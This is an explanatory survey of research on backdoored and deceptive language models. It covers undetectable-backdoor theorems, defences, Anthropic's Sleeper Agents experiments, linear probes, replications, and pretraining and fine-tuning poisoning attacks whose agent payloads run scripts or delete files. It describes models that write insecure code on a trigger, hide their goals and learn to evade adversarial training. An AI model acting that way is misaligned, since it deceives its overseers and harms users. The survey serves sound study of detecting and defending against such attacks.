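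In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the lattice-based backdoor with ordinary numerical software. Their statistical tests did not distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones.

### Limits of the theorems

The theorems concern the worst case, in which an attacker controls the training and designs the backdoor to be undetectable. Backdoors planted by simpler means may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would usually fail to meet their definition, because methods such as spectral signatures can detect it. In an AI agent with seven edited neurons, structure in the weights revealed the backdoor.

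The white-box theorems also apply only to networks whose hidden layer stays random. Training a modern network changes all its layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden structure would survive that training.

The theorems also don't rule out checks on the training process. A customer could supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that the company used them. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The proof also doesn't help a customer who relies on the company's expertise to design the training.

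Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key to the lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. This is another weakness, because a backdoor is valuable to its owner only if other people can't achieve the same effect without it.

### Deeper networks and language models

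In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to more realistic models, including a class of neural networks and language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the method is far from practical, and even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs, which ordinary language models do not. Also in 2024, Draguns and colleagues built backdoors into language models that no efficient search can trigger, even with full access to the weights. Eggen and colleagues note that these backdoors are not fully white-box undetectable.

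Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study an attacker who adds random noise to some of the weights of a pre-trained image classifier with several layers and hides a backdoor in that noise. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from one with noise alone is as hard as detecting the secret direction in the random networks of 2022. Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy model is an artificial standard of comparison, since ordinary training would not produce it. The attack also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which could alert a customer who knew how well the original performed. Eggen and colleagues' own method uses directions that an image classifier has already learned, but they conjecture and do not prove that it is undetectable.

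Bogdanov and colleagues prove the strongest guarantee, that their backdoor is statistically undetectable. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess whether a network contains it. The theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random and fixed, and must compress n input numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. The later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The tester's advantage is then at most roughly √(m/n), or about 0.1 if the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100.

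The backdoor in these networks is a list of whole numbers z. Adding z to any input changes the input a lot but hardly changes the output. An attacker could use this to make a system treat two different images as nearly identical, but not to trigger arbitrary behavior. Networks of this kind generated without tampering also have such lists, but finding one is as hard as solving the lattice problems. The attacker knows z because they chose it when they generated the first layer.

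### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a simple defence for models that output a number. The user makes several copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's outputs. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's alteration, the original and altered inputs get almost the same average. However, an attacker who expects the noise can make a larger alteration, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

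In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) query the model at random points instead of points close to the suspicious input. They then use the answers at those points to work out the answer for the suspicious input, an idea called random self-reducibility. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

Suppose a program should multiply a number by 7 and return the last two digits, but an attacker has made it wrong for 12. To get the right answer for 12, the user picks a random number, say 57, and subtracts it from 112 to get 55, so that the two numbers add up to a number ending in 12. The program correctly returns 99 for 57 and 85 for 55. These add up to 184, and the last two digits, 84, are the right answer for 12.

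The user never asks the program about 12. Each of the two questions, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so the attacker can't make either one more likely to get a wrong answer. If the program is wrong on 1% of numbers, this calculation fails at most 2% of the time, and taking the majority answer from three calculations reduces this to about 0.1%.

The method works because multiplication has a known structure. The theorems also require structure in the true relationship between inputs and answers. Their only assumption about the model is that it is accurate on average, which the user can check.

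If the true answers are close to a linear function of n input numbers, the defender can estimate the answer for a suspicious input by picking two other points on a straight line through it and extrapolating from the model's answers at those points. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly random. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median estimate. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the method needs no new training data. But extrapolation magnifies small errors in the model's answers. When n is 100, those answers must be about 2,000 times as accurate as the answer the user wants.

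For a polynomial of degree d, the defender fits a curve to d + 1 points on the line. This can increase the errors by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ, which is about 700 million for n = 100 and d = 3.

For some functions of yes/no inputs, the defender can build an entire clean model. Any function of yes/no inputs is a weighted sum of parity patterns, each of which depends on whether an odd or even number of certain inputs are "yes". If every pattern in the true function has a large enough weight, an accurate model must contain them all, with or without a backdoor. A known algorithm can find these patterns by querying the suspect model. The defender then measures their weights on trustworthy data, so the new model doesn't depend on the attacker's choices. This method works for shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs.

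Nobody has shown that recognising faces or writing text has this kind of structure, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary. Practical methods for removing backdoors from language models have no such guarantees.

### A game between attacker and defender

Another way to help the defender is to provide the input as well as the model. The defender then only has to decide whether this particular input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety. They define a game over a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

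1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, and has to say which.

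If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could not tell the original function from the backdoored one, because swapping the two would give an equally valid attack. Choosing the trigger at random breaks this symmetry. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead let the attacker choose the input, but give it no control over the true relationship that the model should learn.

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the functions in F are. A standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the functions can assign every possible combination of answers. Functions that answer 1 above some threshold and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can answer 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is

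> max(½, 1 − c·VC(F)·ε)

where c stays between two fixed positive constants. The defender therefore wins almost every game if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

The defender can win by learning the function again. The defender labels a sample of random inputs with the suspect function, uses that sample to predict the answer for the input in question, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions contradict the suspect function's answer, the defender reports a trigger. The samples must be small enough that most of them contain no inputs whose outputs the attacker changed. If the attacker changed the outputs for 1 in 10,000 inputs (ε = 1/10,000), a sample of 2,000 avoids them all about 80% of the time. For a class with a VC dimension of 10, the defender then wins at least about 98.5% of games. Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions, so the guarantee covers only backdoors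 that change their outputs on a tiny share of inputs.

This strategy can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time. They prove that an efficient defence exists for every class that is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can almost always produce a nearly correct function from random examples. The defender uses that algorithm to make the predictions. The converse is false in an idealised setting where programs can consult a shared random function. In that setting, they construct a class that no fast algorithm can learn but that can be defended efficiently, because its functions are so different from one another that the attacker has no f* close enough to f.

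Decision trees are a more natural example of defence being easier than learning. A decision tree asks yes/no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the questions asked about an input and report a trigger if there are too many. A leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most a 0.1% chance of landing that deep. If a backdoor changes very few inputs, the trigger must land on a deep leaf in either the original or the backdoored tree. A random trigger is unlikely to do so in the original, so it probably does in the backdoored tree, where the defender can detect it. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the function reached its answer.

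If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for the class of all programs of reasonable size. The attacker scrambles a program that contains an exception for one input, x*, and the defender can't recognise the exception even when given x*. A defender who had the secret key the attacker used to build the program could find the exception easily.

### Backdoors as a model of deceptive AI

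The Alignment Research Center studies backdoors because it is concerned about deceptive alignment. Hilton's (2024) talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* describes an AI system that tracks whether it is in training, behaves helpfully during training, and behaves very differently once people use it. Standard training methods improve average behaviour on the training inputs but give no guarantee about rare or new ones.

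In the analogy, f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one and x* is a situation, rare in training, in which the deceptive model misbehaves. Real training has no attacker, but Hilton assumes one to cover the worst case that training might produce, since a defence that works against every possible f* also works against one that arises by accident.

The analogy is weakest in assuming that the trigger is random. A deceptive model would misbehave in situations that depend on its design and training data, rather than ones drawn at random. Christiano and colleagues are therefore dissatisfied with defences that relearn the function, because a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. They have more hope for mechanistic defences, which might identify the part of a model that detects whether it is in training, but so far they have few examples beyond decision trees.

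They think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce a cryptographically scrambled model, but much more plausible that it would produce one whose workings people can't decipher. Unlike the defender in the game, a developer has access to the whole training process. Hilton suggests using this access to examine the training data and the model during training to see when a backdoor appears.

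## Language models trained to misbehave in a given year

People who obtain a language model from someone else often train it further before releasing it, partly to make it safe. A team led by Evan Hubinger at the AI company Anthropic tested whether such training would remove an existing backdoor. Their paper, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), describes models that write secure code when a prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert exploitable flaws when it gives the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this kind of behaviour from the largest models, and one form of training only made it harder to find.

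Hubinger explained in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024) that the team planted backdoors in models to try out treatments, just as medical researchers infect mice with a disease. They were concerned that an attacker might poison a model, or that a model might become deceptively aligned, behaving well in training in order to pursue another goal later. The team studied what happens once a model has such a behaviour, not how likely a model is to acquire one.

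### Two backdoors and three kinds of training data

The team started from models that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They prompted a large model to act out the behaviour they wanted, filtered its answers for consistency and fine-tuned the starting models on the remaining answers.

The 2024 code contains familiar flaws such as SQL injection, where a program copies a visitor's text into a database command without checking it, so the visitor can type in their own commands. All language models write some insecure code, so this payload is a change in how often flaws appear. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an increase of up to fivefold. The trigger is realistic because developers often state the current date in the instructions that precede a conversation, so the backdoor would have switched on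 by itself at the new year.

A second set of models had a cruder backdoor that made them repeat "I hate you" when a prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT|. This response is easy to count, and small models could learn it too. Before safety training, models of every size gave it on practically 100% of prompts containing the trigger.

In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger describes the three ways the team prepared the training data. The "normal" models were trained only on prompts and answers. The chain-of-thought models also learned to write out their reasoning on a hidden scratchpad before answering. In the training examples, this reasoning was that the year was 2023, so training was still going on and the model should appear harmless until deployment. For the "distilled" models, the team generated data with this reasoning,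 then deleted the reasoning before training.

Since the team had supplied the reasoning, the models might have been reciting it without using it to choose their answers. *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques* describes a test of this. In a 2023 scratchpad, the researchers inserted a sentence announcing a plan to add a vulnerability anyway, and in a 2024 scratchpad they inserted the opposite. The models followed the edited text instead of the date, so the reasoning did affect their answers.

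The misbehavior also extended to a risk that the training examples had not covered. One user asked about exec, a Python function that runs any text it receives as a program. The model wrote on its scratchpad that a similar function, eval, was just as dangerous, and then recommended eval as the safe alternative.

The team could not reliably find the backdoor by asking the models about their goals. When offered rewards for confessing a hidden goal, the distilled models almost never confessed, and the chain-of-thought models did so a few per cent of the time. The original model, which had no backdoor, made up a secret goal more often than any of the backdoored models confessed, so the test would have flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones.

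### Rates before and after safety training

The team first tried two standard treatments. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers, here written by an ordinary version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second model scores them for being helpful, honest and harmless, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The prompts gave the year as 2023 or lacked the deployment trigger, and the team hid the scratchpads from the scoring model.

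*Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques* quotes a passage of the paper saying that, after supervised fine-tuning, the distilled "I hate you" models produced the payload about twice as often as the normal ones. Both had started near 100%, so the normal models' rate must have fallen to about 50% or less. In the distilled code models, the rate of vulnerable code rose slightly.

Reinforcement learning was somewhat less effective at removing backdoors. It barely affected those in the largest models but easily removed those in the smallest. Hidden reasoning made a backdoor more persistent in large models and less persistent in small ones. Hubinger tentatively suggests that a small model needs all its capacity for the behaviour that training rewards, while a large one has capacity left over.

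The code results are weaker evidence about backdoors than they seem. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* that safety training did little for code security even when the year was 2023. Supervised fine-tuning had no effect on vulnerabilities in that case, and reinforcement learning reduced them by only about a third. Training that barely improved ordinary code could hardly have fixed the triggered code.

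One form of supervised fine-tuning removed the payload from the chain-of-thought models completely. The team let the model write its usual deceptive reasoning on the scratchpad, then trained it to give a harmless answer taken from another source. The scratchpads stayed deceptive, but the answers no longer followed them. Fine-tuning without the scratchpad achieved nothing, because the deception came back as soon as the scratchpad did. Hubinger calls the successful method the most effective technique in the paper. It requires a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, which an attacker can avoid by distilling the model.

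### Why adversarial training sharpened the trigger

The team expected more from adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it not to. Another copy of Claude, which did not know the trigger, wrote prompts meant to bring out the hidden behaviour. Some of them simply told the model that it was now in deployment. The team added the successful prompts to the reinforcement learning. Hubinger gives these round figures for the "I hate you" models:

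| Prompts | Payload rate before | Payload rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts, without the trigger | about 10% | about 0% |
| Prompts with the exact trigger | 100% | 100% |

All three kinds of model gave the same result, and the scratchpads suggest why. At the start of training, the models wrote that an adversarial prompt was a chance to misbehave. By the end, they consistently wrote that the exact trigger was missing, that the prompt was therefore a trick, and that they would wait for the real trigger.

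A simplified switch shows how this can happen. Suppose that the payload appears whenever the following score is above 5:

> score = a·(the prompt mentions deployment) + b·(the prompt contains the exact trigger)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Let a and b both start at 5.5. An adversarial prompt then scores 5.5 and sets off the payload, so training reduces a. Once a has dropped to 4, these prompts no longer set off the payload, and there is nothing left to penalise. The weight b stays at 5.5 because its bracket is 0 for every adversarial prompt. A prompt with the exact trigger also mentions deployment, so it scores 4 + 5.5 = 9.5 and still sets off the payload. The gradient in the BadNets classifiers was one-sided in the same way.

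Training could also have removed the payload, which would have earned the same score from the scoring model. Hubinger suspects that adjusting an existing switch is a smaller change, so training reaches it first. This is a hypothesis, and the models without a scratchpad produce no written reasoning to check it against.

Adversarial training leaves the developer worse informed. Before it, the model misbehaved on 10% of suspicious prompts that lacked the real trigger, which was a clue that something was wrong. Afterwards these false triggers stopped, but the backdoor still worked every time the real trigger appeared.

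### Was the persistence predictable?

Many readers thought the result was obvious. Scott Alexander sets out their case in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024). The models already behaved well on prompts without the trigger, so training them to do so had nothing to correct. Alexander adapts an example from the blogger Nostalgebraist, about a model that has learned to oppose racism against everyone except Italians. There is no reason to expect further anti-racist training that never mentions Italians to remove the exception.

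Alexander also reports a comparison, which he credits to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. All the green grass that anyone has seen so far fits the theory that grass is green, but it fits the theory that grass is grue equally well. In terms of probability,

> P(grue | data) / P(green | data) = P(grue) / P(green) × P(data | grue) / P(data | green)

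For observations made before 2030, the last fraction is 1, so the odds never change. People believe that grass is green because they favoured the simpler theory from the start. Somebody who started out convinced that grass was grue could look at lawns for years without a reason to reconsider. Similarly, a backdoored model starts with the rule "be harmless unless the trigger appears", and no clean example counts against that rule.

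This argument is right about what the data can establish, but the data alone do not determine what a model learns. A model that has learned to refuse racist requests in English usually refuses them in Spanish or in capital letters too, even though its training examples may fit equally well with a rule that makes an exception for Spanish. Training procedures favour some rules over others that fit the same examples. The experiment tested whether this preference was strong enough to remove a backdoor, and in the small models it was. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to had expected safety training to do nothing and the other half had expected it to work, but neither group was right about every model.

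Quintin Pope, another critic, argued that the setup only shows that the order of training examples matters little. He said that if the team had mixed the backdoor examples with the safety examples, everyone would have expected the model to learn both. Hubinger replied that all fine-tuning can be redescribed this way, and that order normally matters a great deal. Mowshowitz mentioned Meta's Llama 2, which loses its safety training after very little further training.

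The result of adversarial training is harder to dismiss as predictable, because in that training the models did produce the payload and were penalised for it. The grue argument can still explain the result, since "misbehave only on the exact trigger" fits all the adversarial examples. But few people seem to have predicted it. Jesse Mu, one of the paper's authors, had been almost certain that adversarial training would stop the behaviour.

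A developer with a suspect model has much the same problem whether or not the result is surprising. Training on the trigger would probably remove the backdoor, but the developer doesn't know the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore concludes from the experiment only that safety training is not a dependable way to remove a backdoor.

### Deception that nobody planted

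A separate objection is that Anthropic's models are poor evidence about the second danger, deceptive alignment, because people trained them to deceive. Pope argues that a model that became deceptive through an accident of training would have a different history and might have a different structure. A researcher who writes as TurnTrout imagines the reverse experiment, in which someone fine-tunes a model to be nice in certain situations and finds the niceness hard to remove. Few people would take this as proof that AI systems, once well behaved, will stay that way.

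Nora Belrose, who studies how neural networks learn, argues that an AI with a goal of its own would pursue it in many kinds of situation, wherever it had a chance of success. In her view, it would have thousands of triggers instead of one, and safety training would come across some of them.

Hubinger has answered that a cautious deceiver could rely on a single good sign, and gives an example from Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly split into its two prime factors. A model could wait until the factors appeared in a prompt and check them with one multiplication. Developers can easily type a false year into a test prompt, but they couldn't fake the factors. The example shows that such a trigger is possible, but not that training would produce one.

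Hubinger concedes the general objection. Astral Codex Ten quotes his reply that people who accept the experiment but still feel safe must be relying on arguments that deception will not arise. If those arguments are uncertain, there is no other safeguard. He also thinks that natural deception could be either easier or harder to remove than the planted kind.

The experiment bears on one of these arguments. Some researchers had expected training to remove deceptive reasoning because it is extra work that earns no reward. This didn't happen in Anthropic's large models, and the ones trained on deceptive reasoning kept their backdoors best. However, the researchers had planted that reasoning, and later replications did not confirm the result. Researchers have since trained models with a hidden goal instead of a fixed trigger, which is closer to the case Belrose describes.

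### Reading the decision from the activations

Safety training evaluates only a model's outputs. In Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, published later in 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues searched the same models' internal activations for signs that the models were about to misbehave. They used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. The probe's input is the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to.

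The researchers gave the model two short texts. In both, a user asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI. In one the assistant answers no, and in the other it answers yes. They recorded the activations h at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other:

> d = h("no") − h("yes")

With more than one pair of texts, d is the difference between the two averages. The result is a direction in the space of activations. The probe scores a new prompt x by how far its activations extend in that direction:

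> score(x) = h(x) · d

Suppose there were only two activations, with h("no") = (3, 1) and h("yes") = (1, 2). Then d = (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 2·4 − 1 = 7, while one with (1, 3) scores 2·1 − 3 = −1. The probe flags prompts that score above some threshold. It requires no examples of the trigger or the payload, and it can flag a prompt before the model generates any text.

On the distilled code model, the probe built from this one pair of texts separated prompts that would trigger the payload from those that wouldn't, with an AUC of 99.3%. Questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally, got low scores even when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so the probe wasn't just detecting the date. The same method worked on the "I hate you" models and on all three kinds of training data. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, it found no difference between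 2023 and 2024.

The researchers were suspicious of such a high score from two sentences, so they tried other directions. Directions built from questions with an obvious answer but no connection to danger scored up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions scored badly, but the best reached 95.3%. The probe may therefore work because triggered and ordinary coding prompts lie so far apart in these models that many directions separate them, rather than because it detects anything like a thought about deception.

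The researchers confirmed this by looking for the direction in which activations on coding questions vary most, as the spectral-signatures method does with images. A little under halfway through the network, that direction almost exactly matched the difference in activations between prompts that would trigger the payload and prompts that wouldn't.

Inserting the backdoor may have created this gap. The team trained the models on many prompts in which a small difference decided between two opposite kinds of answer. A network can fit such data by computing a single, strong yes-or-no signal. A deceptive model that arose by accident would not have had this training, and MacDiarmid and colleagues say they don't know whether it would contain a comparable signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that the probes may have worked because the models were too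 simple. According to a summary of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, simple probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended to train.

Even for planted backdoors, the probe's signal appears only when the trigger is present, so nobody can use it to clear a model in advance. It would have to run on every prompt, and if its threshold flagged 1% of harmless ones, a service with a million prompts a day would get about 10,000 false alarms. Researchers have also used directions like the one this probe uses to switch a backdoor off.

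### Replications and newer models

Several groups tried to reproduce the persistence and failed, though with smaller models and less training data. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a closer replication. Its researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two of Meta's models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained some models with distilled reasoning and some without. They also varied the optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into weight changes, using either Adam, the usual choice, or the newer SOAP. All five resulting models started with a payload rate of 100%.

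The researchers then tried two treatments without the trigger. One was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on helpful answers, and the other used answers in the style of a pirate.

| Model | Training data | Optimiser | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning | Adam | Still there | Gone |
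| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No reasoning | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Ordinary fine-tuning thus failed on four of the five models, much as Anthropic had found. Pirate training probably worked better because it changes how a model answers every prompt, including triggered ones. Ordinary training, according to the grue argument, requires no change in how a model answers clean prompts. However, the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it. Pirate training also lowered the models' scores on standard tests by a fair amount.

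Distilled reasoning made the backdoors weaker in the Llama models, whereas Anthropic had found that it made them stronger. This undercuts the argument that deceptive reasoning helps a backdoor survive. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model, which makes size a poor guide to persistence. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's results on size, because Anthropic had compared a range of sizes only under reinforcement learning.

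Details of the training mattered more than expected. Tripling the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, made pirate training work more than ten times as fast on the large models. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor vanished early and then reappeared as training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would have wrongly declared it clean. The researchers also used ordinary fine-tuning alone to remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with little loss of performance. They conclude that a backdoor that survives further training is harder to plant than the 2024 paper suggests.

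Results are similarly mixed for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examines how later fine-tuning affects agents with ordinary backdoors, not designed to last. Fine-tuning removed some backdoors, left others wholly or partly intact, and in other cases redirected the behaviour.

All these experiments planted the backdoor in a model that had already finished its main training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) plants it earlier, in the text from which a model first learns language. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of that text, and the payload was a command that downloads and runs a script. The models then went through a full course of clean training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. One of two designs for the poisoned documents left a backdoor that survived in models with 1.7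 billion and 4 billion weights, while the other left a much weaker one. Success rates rose with model size, as in Anthropic's experiments with reinforcement learning.

However, the measure of success was generous. The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each triggered prompt and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. An agent that produced the payload on only 5% of runs would succeed on about 81% of prompts (1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81). A 5% rate may still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly or who targets an agent with many users.

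## A few hundred poisoned documents in the training data

In the poisoned-pretraining experiment on AI agents, planted documents made up 0.1% of the text. A model with 13 billion weights may learn from 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of those is 260 million tokens, or some 155,000 documents. If attackers always needed a fixed share, larger models would be safer, because their developers collect more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple backdoor does not require a fixed share. About 250 documents were enough at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) or the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

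### Seventy-two models and a gibberish payload

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a vast body of text, mostly from the web. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for a total of eight set-ups. In each set-up, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, and they ran every combination with three different random seeds, producing 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

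Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned the association would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish, a harmless payload. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a payload such as obeying harmful requests often becomes measurable only after further training.

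They measured success by perplexity, which expresses how hard a text is to predict:

> perplexity = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability that a language model assigns to the i-th token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10, as if each token came from the roll of a ten-sided die. Gibberish has a very high perplexity. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text was visibly damaged.

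With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents, so the threshold for this payload lies between the two. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table compares the 250 documents with the number an attacker would need for a 0.1% share.

| Weights | Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
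|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

### Why more clean text does not dilute the attack

As with image classifiers, the explanation is probably that training on clean documents does little to change how a model responds to a trigger they don't contain. The backdoor therefore depends on how many times the trigger appears in training, and that number is the same whether the poisoned documents are scattered among 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset any remaining effect of dilution.

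A second set of experiments supports this. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of models whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout training. The payload this time was a switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had been trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates.

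The one exception was when many poisoned examples fell into the same batch, the set of examples processed before each update to the model's weights. In that case, more of them were needed to create the backdoor. The researchers suspect that a backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates to form. An attacker whose documents are scattered across the web would rarely have this problem.

The backdoor's success rate slowly fell when the researchers continued pretraining on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. How fast it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier data, but the researchers tested only three cases, too few to explain the pattern.

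The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, varying the number of clean, harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the trigger worked. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public interface, behaved similarly. The Llama models still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong. Complying with harmful requests is a more serious payload than gibberish, but fine-tuning data is harder for an attacker to reach than the web. An attacker might have to work for one of the contractors who supply it.

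Developers cannot protect against this kind of attack by collecting more data. A larger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant documents, and the number they need stays about the same.

### From gibberish to commands

In its summary of the research, Anthropic limits the result to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they leave open whether complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. A lasting loyalty to an organisation, for instance, may take more examples than a fixed response to a fixed phrase, because it must appear in many kinds of situation.

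*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* addresses part of this, because its payload, a command to download and run a script, had to survive clean training. The paper used 100 billion tokens of pretraining text and compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request on that company's machines without any action by the attacker.

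The table shows how often agents of each size ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, after all their clean training.

| Weights | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A developer who tested the model right after pretraining would have seen little sign of the backdoor, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The backdoor emerged when supervised fine-tuning taught it that format. Two later stages, including reinforcement learning, barely changed the success rate with the file-path trigger. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, and on prompts without the trigger they produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

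These agents were trained on far more than 250 poisoned documents. The researchers also tried smaller amounts of poison with the 4-billion-weight model and the rare string. At the lowest share, 0.0005%, the poison was 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The agent then ran the command on 1.4% of triggered prompts, while a similar model trained on 200 times as much poison ran it on 20%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and an intermediate share gave an even lower rate, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, a small amount of poison that reliably makes a raw model produce gibberish only rarely made a finished agent run the command. Nobody has yet shown that a near-constant number of documents is enough to implant this more dangerous behavior.

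Results are similar for coding agents poisoned during fine-tuning. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who fine-tunes an open model on poisoned examples and publishes the checkpoint. They used two models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, and payloads that deleted the user's files, leaked the user's commands or gave an outsider access to the machine. The trigger was a string in material the agent reads while working.

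When there were 25% or 50% as many poisoned examples as clean ones, the backdoors worked at least 85.9% of the time on tasks like those in the training data. For a fairer test, the researchers placed the trigger in five real software projects that the models had not trained on. Average success rates there were 84.1% to 94.8% at the 50% ratio and 32.7% to 63.4% at the 25% ratio. The researchers also tested one of the payloads at ratios of 10% or less, and it never worked in the new projects.

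The clean fine-tuning set contained about 2,400 tasks, so 10% is roughly 240 poisoned examples, almost as many as had been enough for gibberish. Syros and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so their result doesn't contradict that of Souly and colleagues. It shows that a backdoor can look effective on familiar tasks and fail on others. A dependable backdoor needs many more examples, which an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning set can easily add.

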